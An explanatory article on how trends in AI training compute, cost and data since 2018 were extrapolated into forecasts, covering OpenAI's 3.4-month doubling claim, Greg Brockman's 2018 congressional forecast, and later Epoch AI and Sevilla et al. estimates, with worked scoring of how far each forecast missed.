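# How well trends in AI inputs since 2018 have predicted what followed

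## How an input trend becomes a forecast and how it is scored

The inputs to an AI model are the computing power ("compute") used to train it, the data it learns from, and algorithms, meaning the design of the model and of its training. Compute requires chips and money, and running the finished model costs money too. Since 2018, researchers, companies and investors have measured how fast these inputs grow or get cheaper, and they or their readers have used those rates to predict the years ahead.

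People extrapolate inputs because they can count them. AI capability has no agreed unit, and a test stops being informative once models answer nearly all of it. In OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AI and Compute*, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez named algorithms, data and compute as the factors behind progress. They judged algorithms and data hard to track but called compute "unusually quantifiable". Sevilla, Heim and colleagues chose compute for the same reason in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), and were struck by how regularly it had grown. More compute also seemed to improve performance fairly predictably, so forecasting compute looked like a first step towards forecasting what AI could do. Going from compute to capability can add its own errors, so a forecaster can be right about the size of next year's training runs and still be wrong about what the models will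 do.

Most input trends are other trends multiplied together. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) breaks down the growth in training compute, which for leading models doubled about every six months and so grew sixteenfold in two years. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, accounts for a factor of two. The other factor of eight had to come from spending, which had to nearly triple every year. Anyone who extends the compute trend is therefore also implicitly forecasting how much companies will spend.

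### Fitting the line

A model's training compute is the number of FLOP (single arithmetic operations) in its final training run. FLOP/s instead measures a chip's speed in operations per second. Some older sources give training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second sustained for a day, or about 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

A quantity that grows by the same factor every year makes an ever steeper curve on an ordinary graph. On a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis is a tenfold increase, it makes a straight line. So the researcher takes the logarithm of each model's compute, plots it against the release date, and finds the line that leaves the smallest squared gaps to the points:

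log₁₀(compute) = a + b × (years since the start)

Here *a* is the height of the line at the start and *b* is its slope in orders of magnitude (tenfold steps) a year. The annual factor, the multiple by which the quantity grows in a year, is 10 to the power *b*. The doubling time in months, *T*, is 3.61/*b*, so the annual factor also equals 2 to the power 12/*T*.

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) gives its fitted growth rate for cost in all three forms: 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, 2.4x a year, and a doubling time of 9 months (9.5 before rounding). The fit covers 41 models, and release date accounts for 58% of the variation in the logarithm of cost. The other 42% is scatter around the line, which is a lot for a trend that people quote to one decimal place.

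| Doubling time | Annual factor | Orders of magnitude a year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 11.5x | 1.06 | about 205,000x |
| 3.6 months | 10x | 1.00 | 100,000x |
| 5.7 months | 4.3x | 0.63 | about 1,500x |
| 6 months | 4x | 0.60 | 1,024x |
| 9.5 months | 2.4x | 0.38 | about 80x |
| 16 months | 1.7x | 0.23 | about 13x |
| 24 months | 1.4x | 0.15 | about 6x |

The same arithmetic works for quantities that fall, with a halving time in place of a doubling time. If the compute needed for a fixed result halves every 16 months, it falls by a factor of 1.7 each year.

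Careful authors put an interval around the slope. Sevilla and colleagues refitted their line 1,000 times on random resamples of their models, each time multiplying every compute estimate by a random number between one half and two. For September 2012 to February 2022, they got a doubling time of 5.7 months, with a 95% interval from 4.9 to 6.8. Over five years, even this seemingly narrow interval spans growth from about 450x to about 4,900x. It also covers only uncertainty about the past slope, assuming a straight line was the right shape, and doesn't account for whether companies will keep paying.

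The choice of which models to include can change the estimated growth rate as much as the choice of statistical method. OpenAI picked results that were well known, had used a lot of compute for their time, and came with enough detail for an estimate. *Training compute of frontier AI models*, from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps a large public database of such estimates, reports that training compute grew by 5.3x a year between 2010 and May 2024 for models that were among the ten largest at their release. Fitting a line with a bend in 2018 gives 4.2x a year since then. That figure leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that spent most of their training compute on simulated games. When they are included, the best-fitting line with a bend has a recent rate of 3.3x a year. None of these rates is a mistake, and a forecaster has to pick one before knowing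 which will hold.

### Errors in rate, level and date

The two rates that matter most in the early history of these forecasts are 11.5x and 4.3x a year. The faster rate is 2.7 times the slower, and the gap compounds. After five years, the faster line reaches about 205,000 times its starting value and the slower one about 1,500 times, a difference of nearly 140-fold. To be within a factor of three after five years, a forecaster needs an annual growth factor that is right to within about 25%.

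The same miss looks smaller when measured in years. A quantity that grows 4.3x a year still grows 205,000-fold, but takes 8.4 years instead of five.

It helps to distinguish three kinds of error. The rate error is the gap between the forecast annual factor and the actual one. The level error is the gap in the quantity itself at a stated date, best expressed as a ratio, such as ten times too high or three times too low. The date error is the time between the forecast date of an event and the date it happened.

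A forecast can have the right growth rate and still be wrong about the level by a factor of ten. Suppose that in January 2020 a forecaster believes the largest training run so far used 10²³ FLOP, and predicts growth of 4x a year. The forecast then puts the first run of 10²⁶ FLOP at the end of 2024. Growth does turn out to be exactly 4x a year, but the forecaster had missed an unpublished run of 10²⁴ FLOP. The true figure is therefore ten times the forecast on every date, and the first 10²⁶ FLOP run comes in April 2023, about 20 months early.

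A rival forecast starts from the same mistaken 10²³ FLOP and uses a growth rate of 6.3x a year, which is far too high. By January 2025, five years of excess growth have made up for the low start, so the forecast is 9.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP against an actual 1.02 × 10²⁷. It would look accurate if checked that month, but three years later it is almost four times too high.

How bad a miss looks also depends on how fast the quantity grows. When it grows 4x a year, a tenfold error in level equals a timing error of 20 months, while at 1.2x a year, even a twofold error equals nearly four years.

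### Four kinds of statement

Before scoring anything one has to settle what the person claimed, and a sentence about a growth rate can do four quite different jobs.

An input trend can be used to describe the past. For example, OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Amodei and Hernandez added a hedged outlook, writing that past trends could not settle how long the growth would last, but that it would be a mistake to feel confident that it would stop in the short term. Better data can correct the description, but later events can only show that readers were wrong to treat it as a prediction.

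A forecast gives a value for a particular date. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) uses data from 2017 to 2023 to predict how many models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Its median is 165, with a 5% chance of more than 306. Anyone with a good list of models can score this forecast in January 2029. Many forecasts are less definite. Epoch AI recommended growth of 4x to 5x a year as a baseline for expectations and thought it likely to hold in the near future, "absent new bottlenecks or large breakthroughs". This is still a forecast, but Epoch AI can point to the exception if growth slows.

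A conditional projection works out what follows if a trend continues, without asserting that it will. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* projects that, if current trends continue, training runs costing a trillion dollars may arrive by the end of the decade. If spending slows, that won't prove the projection false, because its condition won't have been met. Readers can still check the arithmetic. The paper put the cost of leading systems in 2024 at hundreds of millions of dollars, and six years of tripling would turn even $1 billion into only $729 billion, so the projection runs somewhat ahead of its own growth rate. Readers can also score whether the trend continued, which is what most of them care about. People retelling a projection can easily drop the "if" and mistakenly present it as a forecast.

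Finally, an author may extend a trend to show that it cannot continue. Lohn and Musser (2022), whose argument Sevilla and colleagues summarise, calculated how much money the 3.4-month doubling time would require if it continued. They concluded that cost, hardware supply and engineering difficulty made the growth unsustainable, and that a slowdown might already have begun. They predicted that growth would slow, so the fair test is whether and when it did, and whether it slowed for the reasons they gave, not whether spending reached the enormous sums they calculated.

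### How anyone learns the outcome

When a forecast is about training compute, the outcome it is scored against is usually an estimate. Developers seldom report how much compute they used, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Outsiders can estimate it in two main ways.

One starts from the hardware:

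training compute = number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve in practice, typically 20% to 60% for language models. OpenAI's worked example is AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, whose reported training time was five to six days on two graphics chips. At a peak speed of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s per chip and 33% utilisation, the training used about 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, or 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

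The other way counts the operations that the model's design requires:

training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it reads. The 6 in the formula comes from the operations each parameter requires per token, about two to process the token and about four to work out how the parameter should change. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A more detailed calculation that accounts for text length gives a slightly higher figure, 4.06 × 10²⁵. For AlexNet, counting operations gives 0.0054 petaflop/s-days, close to the hardware figure.

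When both methods have the information they need, they agree to within a factor of two. OpenAI aimed for accuracy within a factor of two to three. Errors of that size matter little in a trend fitted to a hundred models, because independent errors largely cancel. They can't cancel in a forecast about a single record-breaking run, and on a trend of 4.3x a year, an error of a factor of three equals nine months of growth.

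The uncertainty is far greater for secretive developers, and it can make a test of a forecast look stronger than it is. Epoch AI checked its growth rates by projecting them forward from GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of May 2020, which took 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. For March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, growth of 4x a year gives 10²⁵ FLOP and growth of 5x gives 3 × 10²⁵. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is between them, at 2 × 10²⁵. But Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database, places that estimate in the loosest of three confidence grades, because it depends on secondhand reports about the hardware and the training time. That grade stands for a 90% interval of 31x in either direction, which is consistent with any growth rate from about 1.3x to 15x a year since GPT-3. The match is therefore mildly encouraging, but it is too imprecise to show whether 4x or 5x is closer to the true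 rate.

When outsiders know neither the chips used to train a model nor its parameter count, Epoch AI sometimes estimates its training compute from its test scores, by comparing it with models whose compute it knows. It advises researchers to leave such estimates out of any study of how compute relates to test scores, because the reasoning would be circular. Erben and colleagues point out that developers now also spend compute on generating artificial training data and on longer reasoning while a model is in use, and that the boundaries of "training" have blurred. Two people counting in good faith may therefore get different compute figures for the same model.

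Disclosure has meanwhile worsened. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive models. Stanford HAI also reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades AI companies on what they disclose, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Presenting that index, Stanford University (2025) called the whole industry "systemically opaque" about training compute, among other things.

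Secrecy can bias a trend as well as make it less certain. Stanford HAI notes that reported parameter counts have been flat since about 2022, and that the missing figures probably hide further growth. Compute trends can be distorted in the same way. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A year without a new record in such a list may mean that nobody trained a larger model, or that somebody did but didn't disclose it.

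The developers must have better numbers. The European Union's AI Act requires them to notify the Commission of general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that their estimates must be accurate to within 30%. Some voluntary disclosure also continues. In late 2026 OpenAI published internal figures for perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the release but objected that perplexity covers only the first stage of training and that differences in how companies split text into tokens make their figures hard to compare. Outsiders also still have to estimate the compute behind each model, because perplexity figures don't provide it.

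## The 2018 claim that training compute doubled every 3.4 months

The chart in OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) has 15 labelled points. It begins with AlexNet in 2012 and ends in late 2017 with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, two programs from Google's DeepMind that learned board games by playing against themselves. Between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, the compute used in the largest training runs grew more than 300,000-fold, and the best-fitting line has a doubling time of 3.4 months. At the pace of Moore's law, compute would have grown sevenfold over the same period.

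Amodei and Hernandez published the analysis on 16 May 2018. They plotted the compute used to train individual models, rather than chip speed or data centre size, because they thought it was most likely to track how powerful the best models were. Their 15 systems included image recognisers, translation and speech systems, a bot for the video game Dota 2, and DQN, which learned Atari games in 2013 with about 1/200 of the compute AlexNet had used the year before.

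"AI and Compute" separately listed some influential work that had needed little compute. One example was the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design on which GPT-3 and GPT-4 are built. Training that model took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about 20,000 times less than AlphaGo Zero took in the same year. The 3.4-month trend therefore describes the experiments that used the most compute, and plenty of important research used far less.

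### Counting the operations

OpenAI counted the operations used to train AlexNet. Classifying one image takes AlexNet about 0.75 billion steps, each a multiplication and an addition, or 1.5 billion operations. Training on an image takes three times as many, because the parameters must also be adjusted. AlexNet went through its training set of 1.2 million images 90 times, which brings the total to 0.0054 petaflop/s-days. The estimate from chips and training time was 0.0058.

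OpenAI printed both results for four other systems as well:

| System | Counting operations (petaflop/s-days) | From chips and training time (petaflop/s-days) | Larger ÷ smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images) | 0.0054 | 0.0058 | 1.1 |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | 0.085 | 0.093 | 1.1 |
| VGG (images) | 0.098 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| DeepSpeech2 (speech) | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.2 |
| Neural Architecture Search | 22 | 31 | 1.4 |

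None of these gaps matters for a trend that covers more than five orders of magnitude. They also suggest that OpenAI's usual guess of 33% utilisation was reasonable.

The figures near the top of the chart are less certain. For Google's Neural Machine Translation, OpenAI knew the chips and training time of a research version, which imply about 2.5 petaflop/s-days of compute. The production version used 100 to 1,000 times more data but went through it once instead of ten times, so it needed between 10 and 100 times more compute. OpenAI multiplied by about 32, the geometric mean of that range, to get 79 petaflop/s-days, so most of that figure comes from an informed guess about scale.

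Neural Architecture Search used its 22 petaflop/s-days to train 12,800 candidate networks in search of a good design, which only loosely fits the description of compute "used to train a single model". The same is true of the compute AlphaGo Zero used to simulate games. The systems at the lower end of the line, however, are mostly single networks that learned from a fixed set of examples.

Even so, later evidence supports the claim as a description of the past. Sevilla and colleagues analysed 31 systems from the same period and found a doubling time of 3.7 months, though with a wide interval of 2.8 to 6.2 months.

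### Four eras in six years

OpenAI divided the growth into four eras. Before 2012, researchers rarely used graphics chips for machine learning, so training runs as large as those on the chart were hard to do. From 2012 to 2014, most results used one to eight graphics chips, each rated at 1 to 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s, for a total of 0.001 to 0.1 petaflop/s-days.

Between 2014 and 2016, the large experiments ran on 10 to 100 chips, each about five times faster than earlier ones, and used 0.1 to 10 petaflop/s-days of compute. The usual way to spread training over many chips is to give each chip a different share of the examples. This brought diminishing returns as more chips were added, so much larger runs had little value.

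In 2016 and 2017, several techniques raised that ceiling, at least for some applications. Researchers learned to train on very large batches of examples, automated the search for network designs, and used expert iteration, in which a program learns from the results of its own look-ahead search. Specialised chips and faster connections between chips also helped.

Faster and cheaper chips thus explain only part of the trend. OpenAI attributed most of it to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Each of the later eras began when someone removed an obstacle to using more chips. Continuing the trend would have meant removing further obstacles at the same pace and paying far more for each tenfold increase than for the one before.

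### A correction and an addendum

OpenAI later changed the doubling time in the opening paragraph of its 2018 analysis from 3.5 to 3.4 months. It also changed the Moore's law comparison from an 18-month doubling, or a 12-fold increase over the period, to a two-year doubling, or a 7-fold increase. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, preserved the original wording.

The original caption already gave the fitted line as 3.43 months, so the correction to the doubling time only made the text match the chart. The change to Moore's law matters more to OpenAI's comparison, because it nearly halves the growth under Moore's law that readers were meant to compare with the 300,000-fold rise. But a tenth of a month isn't negligible in a projection. Over five years, a 3.5-month doubling time gives growth of about 145,000x, compared with 205,000x for 3.4 months.

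In November 2019 OpenAI added 11 older systems to its analysis, starting with the perceptron, a simple learning machine from 1959. The compute used to train these systems had doubled about every two years until 2012. The estimates are meant to be accurate only to an order of magnitude, since many old papers leave out details of the computers. OpenAI also noticed that the field's booms and busts had barely affected training compute.

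Hao (2019), in *The computing power needed to train AI is now rising seven times faster than ever before*, reported the addendum on 11 November. The "seven times" is the ratio of the two doubling times, 24 months and 3.4 months. The "now" has weaker support, because the new data were all from before 2012 and couldn't show whether the fast trend was still going. OpenAI also described its modern era as running "from 2012 to now", but the latest system labelled on its new chart was AlphaZero, which was almost two years old.

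### What OpenAI expected

In May 2018, OpenAI warned against confidence that the trend would soon stop, and thought it could continue for "several more years" with enough economic incentive. It pointed to the many start-ups designing AI chips and to new methods of parallel training that researchers could combine. Companies were also still using most of their neural-network compute to run models, so they had large fleets of chips they could switch to training.

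OpenAI also expected cost to eventually limit the number of chips, and physics to limit their efficiency. It believed that the hardware behind the largest runs had cost single-digit millions of dollars, against a world hardware budget of $1 trillion a year, and concluded that absolute limits were "far away". The gap was large, but unless hardware became much cheaper, continuing the trend would require spending to rise about tenfold a year, which would take it from $5 million to $1 trillion in little more than five years.

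These statements are difficult to score. The trend stopped almost as soon as OpenAI published it, so a confident prediction that it would stop would have been correct, but not necessarily justified by the evidence available in May 2018. That evidence was a steep trend followed by seven months without a new record. The largest training run would have grown fourfold in that time had the trend continued, but seven months is too short a gap to show much. In the 2019 addendum, OpenAI wrote that it was "very uncertain" about the future but found it difficult to be confident that the rapid increase would stop. This was fairly accurate if read loosely, as a statement about rapid growth rather than about a 3.4-month doubling time.

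Readers and OpenAI's own staff were less careful. In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, Garfinkel found that people commonly treated the data as a reason to expect extremely capable systems sooner, and argued that one could just as easily draw the opposite conclusion. He also gave the doubling time as three months. Rounding 3.4 months down to three raises the implied growth from 11.5x to 16x a year, which makes a five-year projection about five times larger.

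### Brockman's forecast to Congress

On 26 June 2018, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and chief technology officer, told members of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology that compute in the largest training runs had been doubling every three and a half months, and that "we expect this to continue for the next five years" (*Artificial Intelligence*, official hearing transcript, 2018). He added that this would require only proven hardware, not a breakthrough such as quantum or optical computing.

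Brockman's next sentence shows that by "this" he meant growth at the full rate for the full five years, not just rapid growth of some kind. He compared the past increase to a phone battery's life going from one day to 800 years, and the increase over the next five years to its going from 800 years to 100 million. The first step is the 300,000-fold increase. The second is a factor of 125,000, close to the 145,000 that a 3.5-month doubling time gives over five years. Later in the hearing he spoke of "about ten orders of magnitude", which is roughly the two steps combined.

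Brockman made a weaker claim in his written statement, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, where he wrote that OpenAI expected the trend to continue but did not say for how long. He gave the five-year period in a separate claim, that current computing methods allowed "substantial increases in compute each year". This means that such increases were possible, not that they would happen or be tenfold. He supported the claim by saying that OpenAI was tracking more than 45 hardware start-ups, most of them building on proven technology.

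He was also more cautious about what the compute would achieve. He told the committee that OpenAI did not know whether it would be enough for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. He claimed only that nobody could confidently rule it out. He used the growth rate to support that judgement, though the judgement doesn't depend on the exact rate.

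Two weeks after the hearing, Carey (2018) called the forecast "a bold prediction" in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, because he calculated that the trend would become too expensive for private companies before the five years were up.

Brockman was still using the figure in 2019, when he told a conference that compute had grown tenfold each year since 2012 and repeated the phone battery comparison, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI explainability and reasoning should inform future AI models*. By then, well over a year had passed without any known training run clearly using more compute than AlphaGo Zero. By the middle of 2019, average growth in record training compute since AlexNet had fallen to about 6x a year.

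### The score in mid-2023

Carey gives AlphaGo Zero's training compute as 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. A projection from that figure also needs a starting date, which could reasonably be either October 2017, when DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, or June 2018, when the hearing took place. If the record doubled every 3.5 months from October 2017, somebody should have trained a model with about five times as much compute by the time of the hearing. But Brockman spoke of "the next five years", and he took the 300,000-fold increase as the position in June 2018. Starting from the hearing favors his projection, because it ignores the eight months in which no new record had appeared.

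For the outcome, the best comparison is GPT-4, the largest run then known, at the 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates.

| Clock starts | Doubling time | Forecast for June 2023 | Multiple of GPT-4's estimated compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | 3.5 months | 2.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP | about 1,200 |
| June 2018 | 3.4 months | 3.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP | about 1,600 |
| October 2017 | 3.5 months | 1.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP | about 5,700 |
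| October 2017 | 3.4 months | 1.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP | about 8,400 |

Moving the start date by eight months changes the forecast's error fivefold, and using OpenAI's corrected doubling time changes it by a further factor of about 1.4. The top row probably gives the fairest figure, since it uses the doubling time Brockman gave and the period he named. By that figure, his forecast was more than a thousand times too high.

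The evidence about GPT-4's training compute is weak, but the forecast would be too high even at the top of Epoch AI's interval. That figure is 31 times the central estimate, and the forecast is nearly 40 times that. To match the forecast, an unpublished run would have needed more than a thousand times the central estimate for GPT-4.

Brockman's forecast implied that training compute would grow 10.8x a year, but it actually grew 2.6x a year, measured from the hearing. At the forecast rate, a run of GPT-4's size would have come in mid-2020, about two years and eight months earlier than it did. As of September 2026, training runs had still not reached the level that Brockman forecast for mid-2023. The largest run Epoch AI listed at that point, Grok 4, had used about one forty-sixth of that compute.

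Brockman was right that growth would continue to outpace Moore's law. Doubling every two years for five years would have increased the record about sixfold, but it rose about 125-fold. In orders of magnitude, Moore's law gives an increase of 0.8, the forecast was 5.2, and the actual increase was 2.1. A prediction based on Moore's law would have been off by 1.3 orders of magnitude, less than half the forecast's error of 3.1.

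The hardware was not the obvious problem either. OpenAI built GPT-3 and GPT-4 without quantum or optical computers, as Brockman had said developers could. He showed at most that nothing in the technology had to stop the trend. But OpenAI had attributed most of the past growth to developers using and paying for more chips, so a forecast of that growth needed an argument about budgets.

### Less than one doubling in three years

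Most of the gap between the 3.4-month trend and actual training compute had opened by early 2021. GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, used 3 × 10²³ FLOP, less than twice OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero. The record had therefore less than doubled in the roughly three years after OpenAI's analysis, compared with about ten doublings in the three years before it.

To return to OpenAI's trend line at that point, someone would have had to train a model with about 100 times the compute of GPT-3. GPT-3 cost perhaps $5 million to $12 million, and the larger run might have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion. No company was then known to have spent close to that much on one model.

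For a time, whether the trend had stopped depended on how much compute had gone into one system, DeepMind's AlphaStar. Announced in January 2019, it learned the strategy game StarCraft II by playing against versions of itself. DeepMind wrote, ambiguously, that it had used 16 of Google's specialised chips for each agent, over 14 days. If some 600 agents each used 16 chips for the full 14 days, the total was about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would have kept the trend roughly on course. But the agents joined the training one after another, so the 600 were probably not all training at once. For a later and larger version, DeepMind described 12 agents, each training on 32 chips for 44 days. That comes to about 6 × 10²² FLOP, which is less than half of AlphaGo Zero's compute and a fortieth of the higher estimate.

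### How the AlphaGo systems tilted the line

In a least-squares fit, a point in the middle of the period mainly shifts the line up or down, while a point at either end also changes its slope, and changes it more the further the point lies from the others. AlphaGo Zero came at the end of OpenAI's series and far above most of it.

OpenAI published compute figures for 11 of its 15 systems. A straight-line fit to those figures and Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero, with each system dated by its month of release, gives a doubling time of about 3.3 months, close to OpenAI's own. Leaving out AlphaGo Zero lengthens the doubling time to about 3.6 months, which reduces annual growth from about 13x to 10x and a five-year projection by a factor of nearly four. This is a considerable effect for one system, but most of the trend's steepness remains. Compute grew about tenfold a year in the years up to 2016,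 starting from experiments that ran on one or two graphics chips.

AlphaGo Zero had a larger effect on the starting level for projections. The trend line through the other 11 systems reaches about 60 petaflop/s-days in October 2017. AlphaGo Zero used 30 times as much, which put it about a year and a half ahead of even that steep trend. As a result, the shortfall in early 2021 was about 100-fold when measured from OpenAI's line, but more than 2,000-fold when measured from a projection that started at AlphaGo Zero and doubled every 3.4 months.

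OpenAI's trend line would have been steeper still if its chart had included AlphaGo Master, an earlier version of AlphaGo Zero. In Sevilla and colleagues' database, AlphaGo Master used 22 times as much compute in January 2017 as any system before it, and AlphaGo Zero used twice as much as that nine months later. Their estimate for AlphaGo Zero is about double OpenAI's. By their figures, even GPT-3 used slightly less compute than AlphaGo Zero, and no system used more until August 2021. DeepMind had been willing to use far more compute on Go than anyone would use on another system for years. Self-play also makes it easier to use that much, because thousands of chips can play separate games at the same time.

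The size of the slowdown after 2017 depends on the starting point. From AlphaGo Zero to GPT-4, the record for training compute grew only 2.4x a year. Measured from the trend line through the other 11 systems, growth to GPT-3 and then to GPT-4 was between 4.5x and 5x a year. This comparison is rough because it sets a line through several systems against single record runs, but it agrees with the 4x to 5x a year that Epoch AI later found across several sets of models. The true rate seems to have fallen by about half, from 10x a year to somewhat under 5x. The record grew more slowly than that because AlphaGo Zero was so far above the trend line.

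## Later estimates of training compute growth and how well they predicted

In 2022 Sevilla and colleagues repeated OpenAI's analysis with a far larger collection of 123 systems going back to 1952, including 93 released between AlexNet and February 2022. From those 93, they estimated that training compute doubled every 5.7 months (interval 4.9 to 6.8), or grew 4.3x a year, compared with OpenAI's estimate of 11.5x.

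The two collections roughly agreed over the period OpenAI studied, so the disagreement came from later systems, or from fitting one trend line to systems that followed two different trends. Sevilla and colleagues worked out both explanations, which lead to very different forecasts.

### One slowing trend or two lines

The simpler explanation is that there was a single trend and it slowed. Training compute across all systems doubled every 3.7 months up to December 2017 and every 4.5 months afterwards. Both doubling times are shorter than the 5.7 months for the whole period because the earlier trend line ends at about 10²¹ FLOP and the later one starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹, twenty times lower. That drop makes a single line fitted to all the data flatter than either of the two. The change in slope is weak evidence of a slowdown by itself, since the two intervals (2.8 to 6.2 months and 3.3 to 7.1)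 mostly overlap.

The other explanation, which Sevilla and colleagues preferred, is that a few very large systems formed a separate trend from late 2015, beginning with AlphaGo. They used 10 to 100 times as much compute as other systems at the time. Without them, the ordinary systems show no slowdown, with compute doubling every 4.5 months before the end of 2017 and every 4.2 months after it. Compute for the very large systems doubled only every 9 to 11 months, depending on the period and on which systems are counted. On this account, OpenAI's trend line was so steep because it ran from ordinary systems in 2012 to very large ones in 2017.

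Sevilla and colleagues preferred two lines because they better fitted the years after 2017, when the record had barely moved, and because the very large systems seemed to reflect a sharp change in funding. The costs they cite don't support the funding argument very well. They put AlphaGo Zero at $35 million, AlphaStar at $12 million and GPT-3 at $4.6 million, so the most famous projects were getting cheaper. That looks more like one company's unusual spending on games than a lasting new class of budget.

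Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the very large systems by eye, then chose a statistical threshold that reproduced the selection. Lowering the threshold to include 32 systems instead of 20 raised the doubling time only from 10.3 to 11.6 months. The small number of systems was a larger source of uncertainty. For the 15 very large systems released after AlphaZero, the doubling time was 8.7 months, with an interval of 5.4 to 14.6 months. They said that the slow growth might be noise and that they were not confident in the distinction. If the slowdown was real, they suspected the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of splitting one model across many chips, limits on budgets, or undisclosed large models.

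Projecting the two lines forward raises a further problem, because they converge. In February 2022 they were about 20-fold apart, and the lower one was rising twice as fast. At the rates since AlphaZero, ordinary systems would have caught up with the very large ones by early 2025, ending the distinction between them unless the largest runs sped up first.

### From Megatron-Turing NLG to Grok 4

When Sevilla and colleagues fitted their trend lines, the largest language model was Megatron-Turing NLG, which Microsoft and Nvidia announced in October 2021. Training it took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly four times as much compute as GPT-3. The table projects record training compute from that model using four of their doubling times, and compares the results with Epoch AI's estimates for three later models.

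| Model | Estimated FLOP | 4.5 months | 5.7 months | 8.7 months | 10.7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Gemini Ultra (December 2023) | 5 × 10²⁵ | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | 6.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 2.9 × 10²⁶ | 4.3 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |

The slow trend for very large systems underestimated training compute by a factor of four to six for GPT-4 and 12 to 23 for Grok 4. Even at its faster rate, the trend doesn't reach a training run of Grok 4's size until early 2028, about two and a half years too late.

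The estimate of GPT-4's training compute is too uncertain to rule out the slow line. Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is better evidence because Meta published its parameter count and the number of training tokens. Its training compute of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP is two to four times the record that the slow line gives for that date, and the actual record was probably higher.

The 5.7-month doubling time did best overall, missing by about a factor of two in each row. The 4.5-month rate was closer for the first two models and then overshot. Both rates came from fits to notable systems of every size and weren't really forecasts of the record. Applying them to the largest run assumes that compute for the largest runs grows at the same rate as for other notable systems. Between Megatron-Turing NLG and Grok 4, the record doubled about every 5.2 months, which is inside the interval around the 5.7-month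 estimate and just outside the interval around the 8.7-month estimate.

The account that better explained the previous four years therefore gave the worse forecast. The record had stood still after 2017 largely because AlphaGo Zero used far more compute than other models of its time, while language models were starting from a low base. Epoch AI later found that the training compute of notable language models grew by 9.5x a year between June 2017 and May 2024, and that they reached the overall frontier around mid-2020. From then on, the largest language models were also the largest models of any kind, so growth in their compute determined how fast the record rose.

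### How Epoch AI arrived at 4x to 5x a year

Epoch AI updated the 2022 analysis in May 2024, with three times as many compute estimates. It dropped the category of very large systems and defined frontier models as those among the ten largest at their release, which made the selection less sensitive to outliers. The figure of 4x to 5x a year summarises several fits:

| Models | Period | Growth a year | 90% interval |
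|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x |
| Notable models | February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4x | 1.5x to 11.8x |
| Ten largest, without AlphaGo Master and Zero | since 2018 | 4.2x | 3.6x to 4.9x |
| Ten largest language models | since mid-2020 | 5.0x | 3.1x to 7.3x |
| OpenAI's largest | since August 2017 | 5x | 3x to 10x |
| Google DeepMind's largest | since July 2012 | 5x | 4x to 6x |
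| Meta AI's largest | since July 2015 | 7x | 5x to 10x |

The agreement is less impressive than seven rows suggest, because the same models keep turning up. GPT-4 belongs in five of the seven.

For each group, Epoch AI compared a straight line on the logarithmic scale with a line that bends, a line that jumps, and a curve that keeps getting steeper. It scored each on how closely it fit the data, with a penalty for extra parameters, so lower scores are better. For the ten largest models without the two AlphaGo systems, the straight line scored 222, the bend 201.5 and the jump 203. The data therefore favour a break around 2018 but hardly distinguish a bend from a jump. The bend gives recent growth of 4.2x a year and the jump 4.8x, so after five years the jump's forecast is about twice as high.

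Epoch AI offered a possible explanation for the break. Before 2018, experiments used little of the compute already available, so researchers could grow them quickly by using more. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips. Epoch AI said it was not confident in this explanation, and the break could have many other causes.

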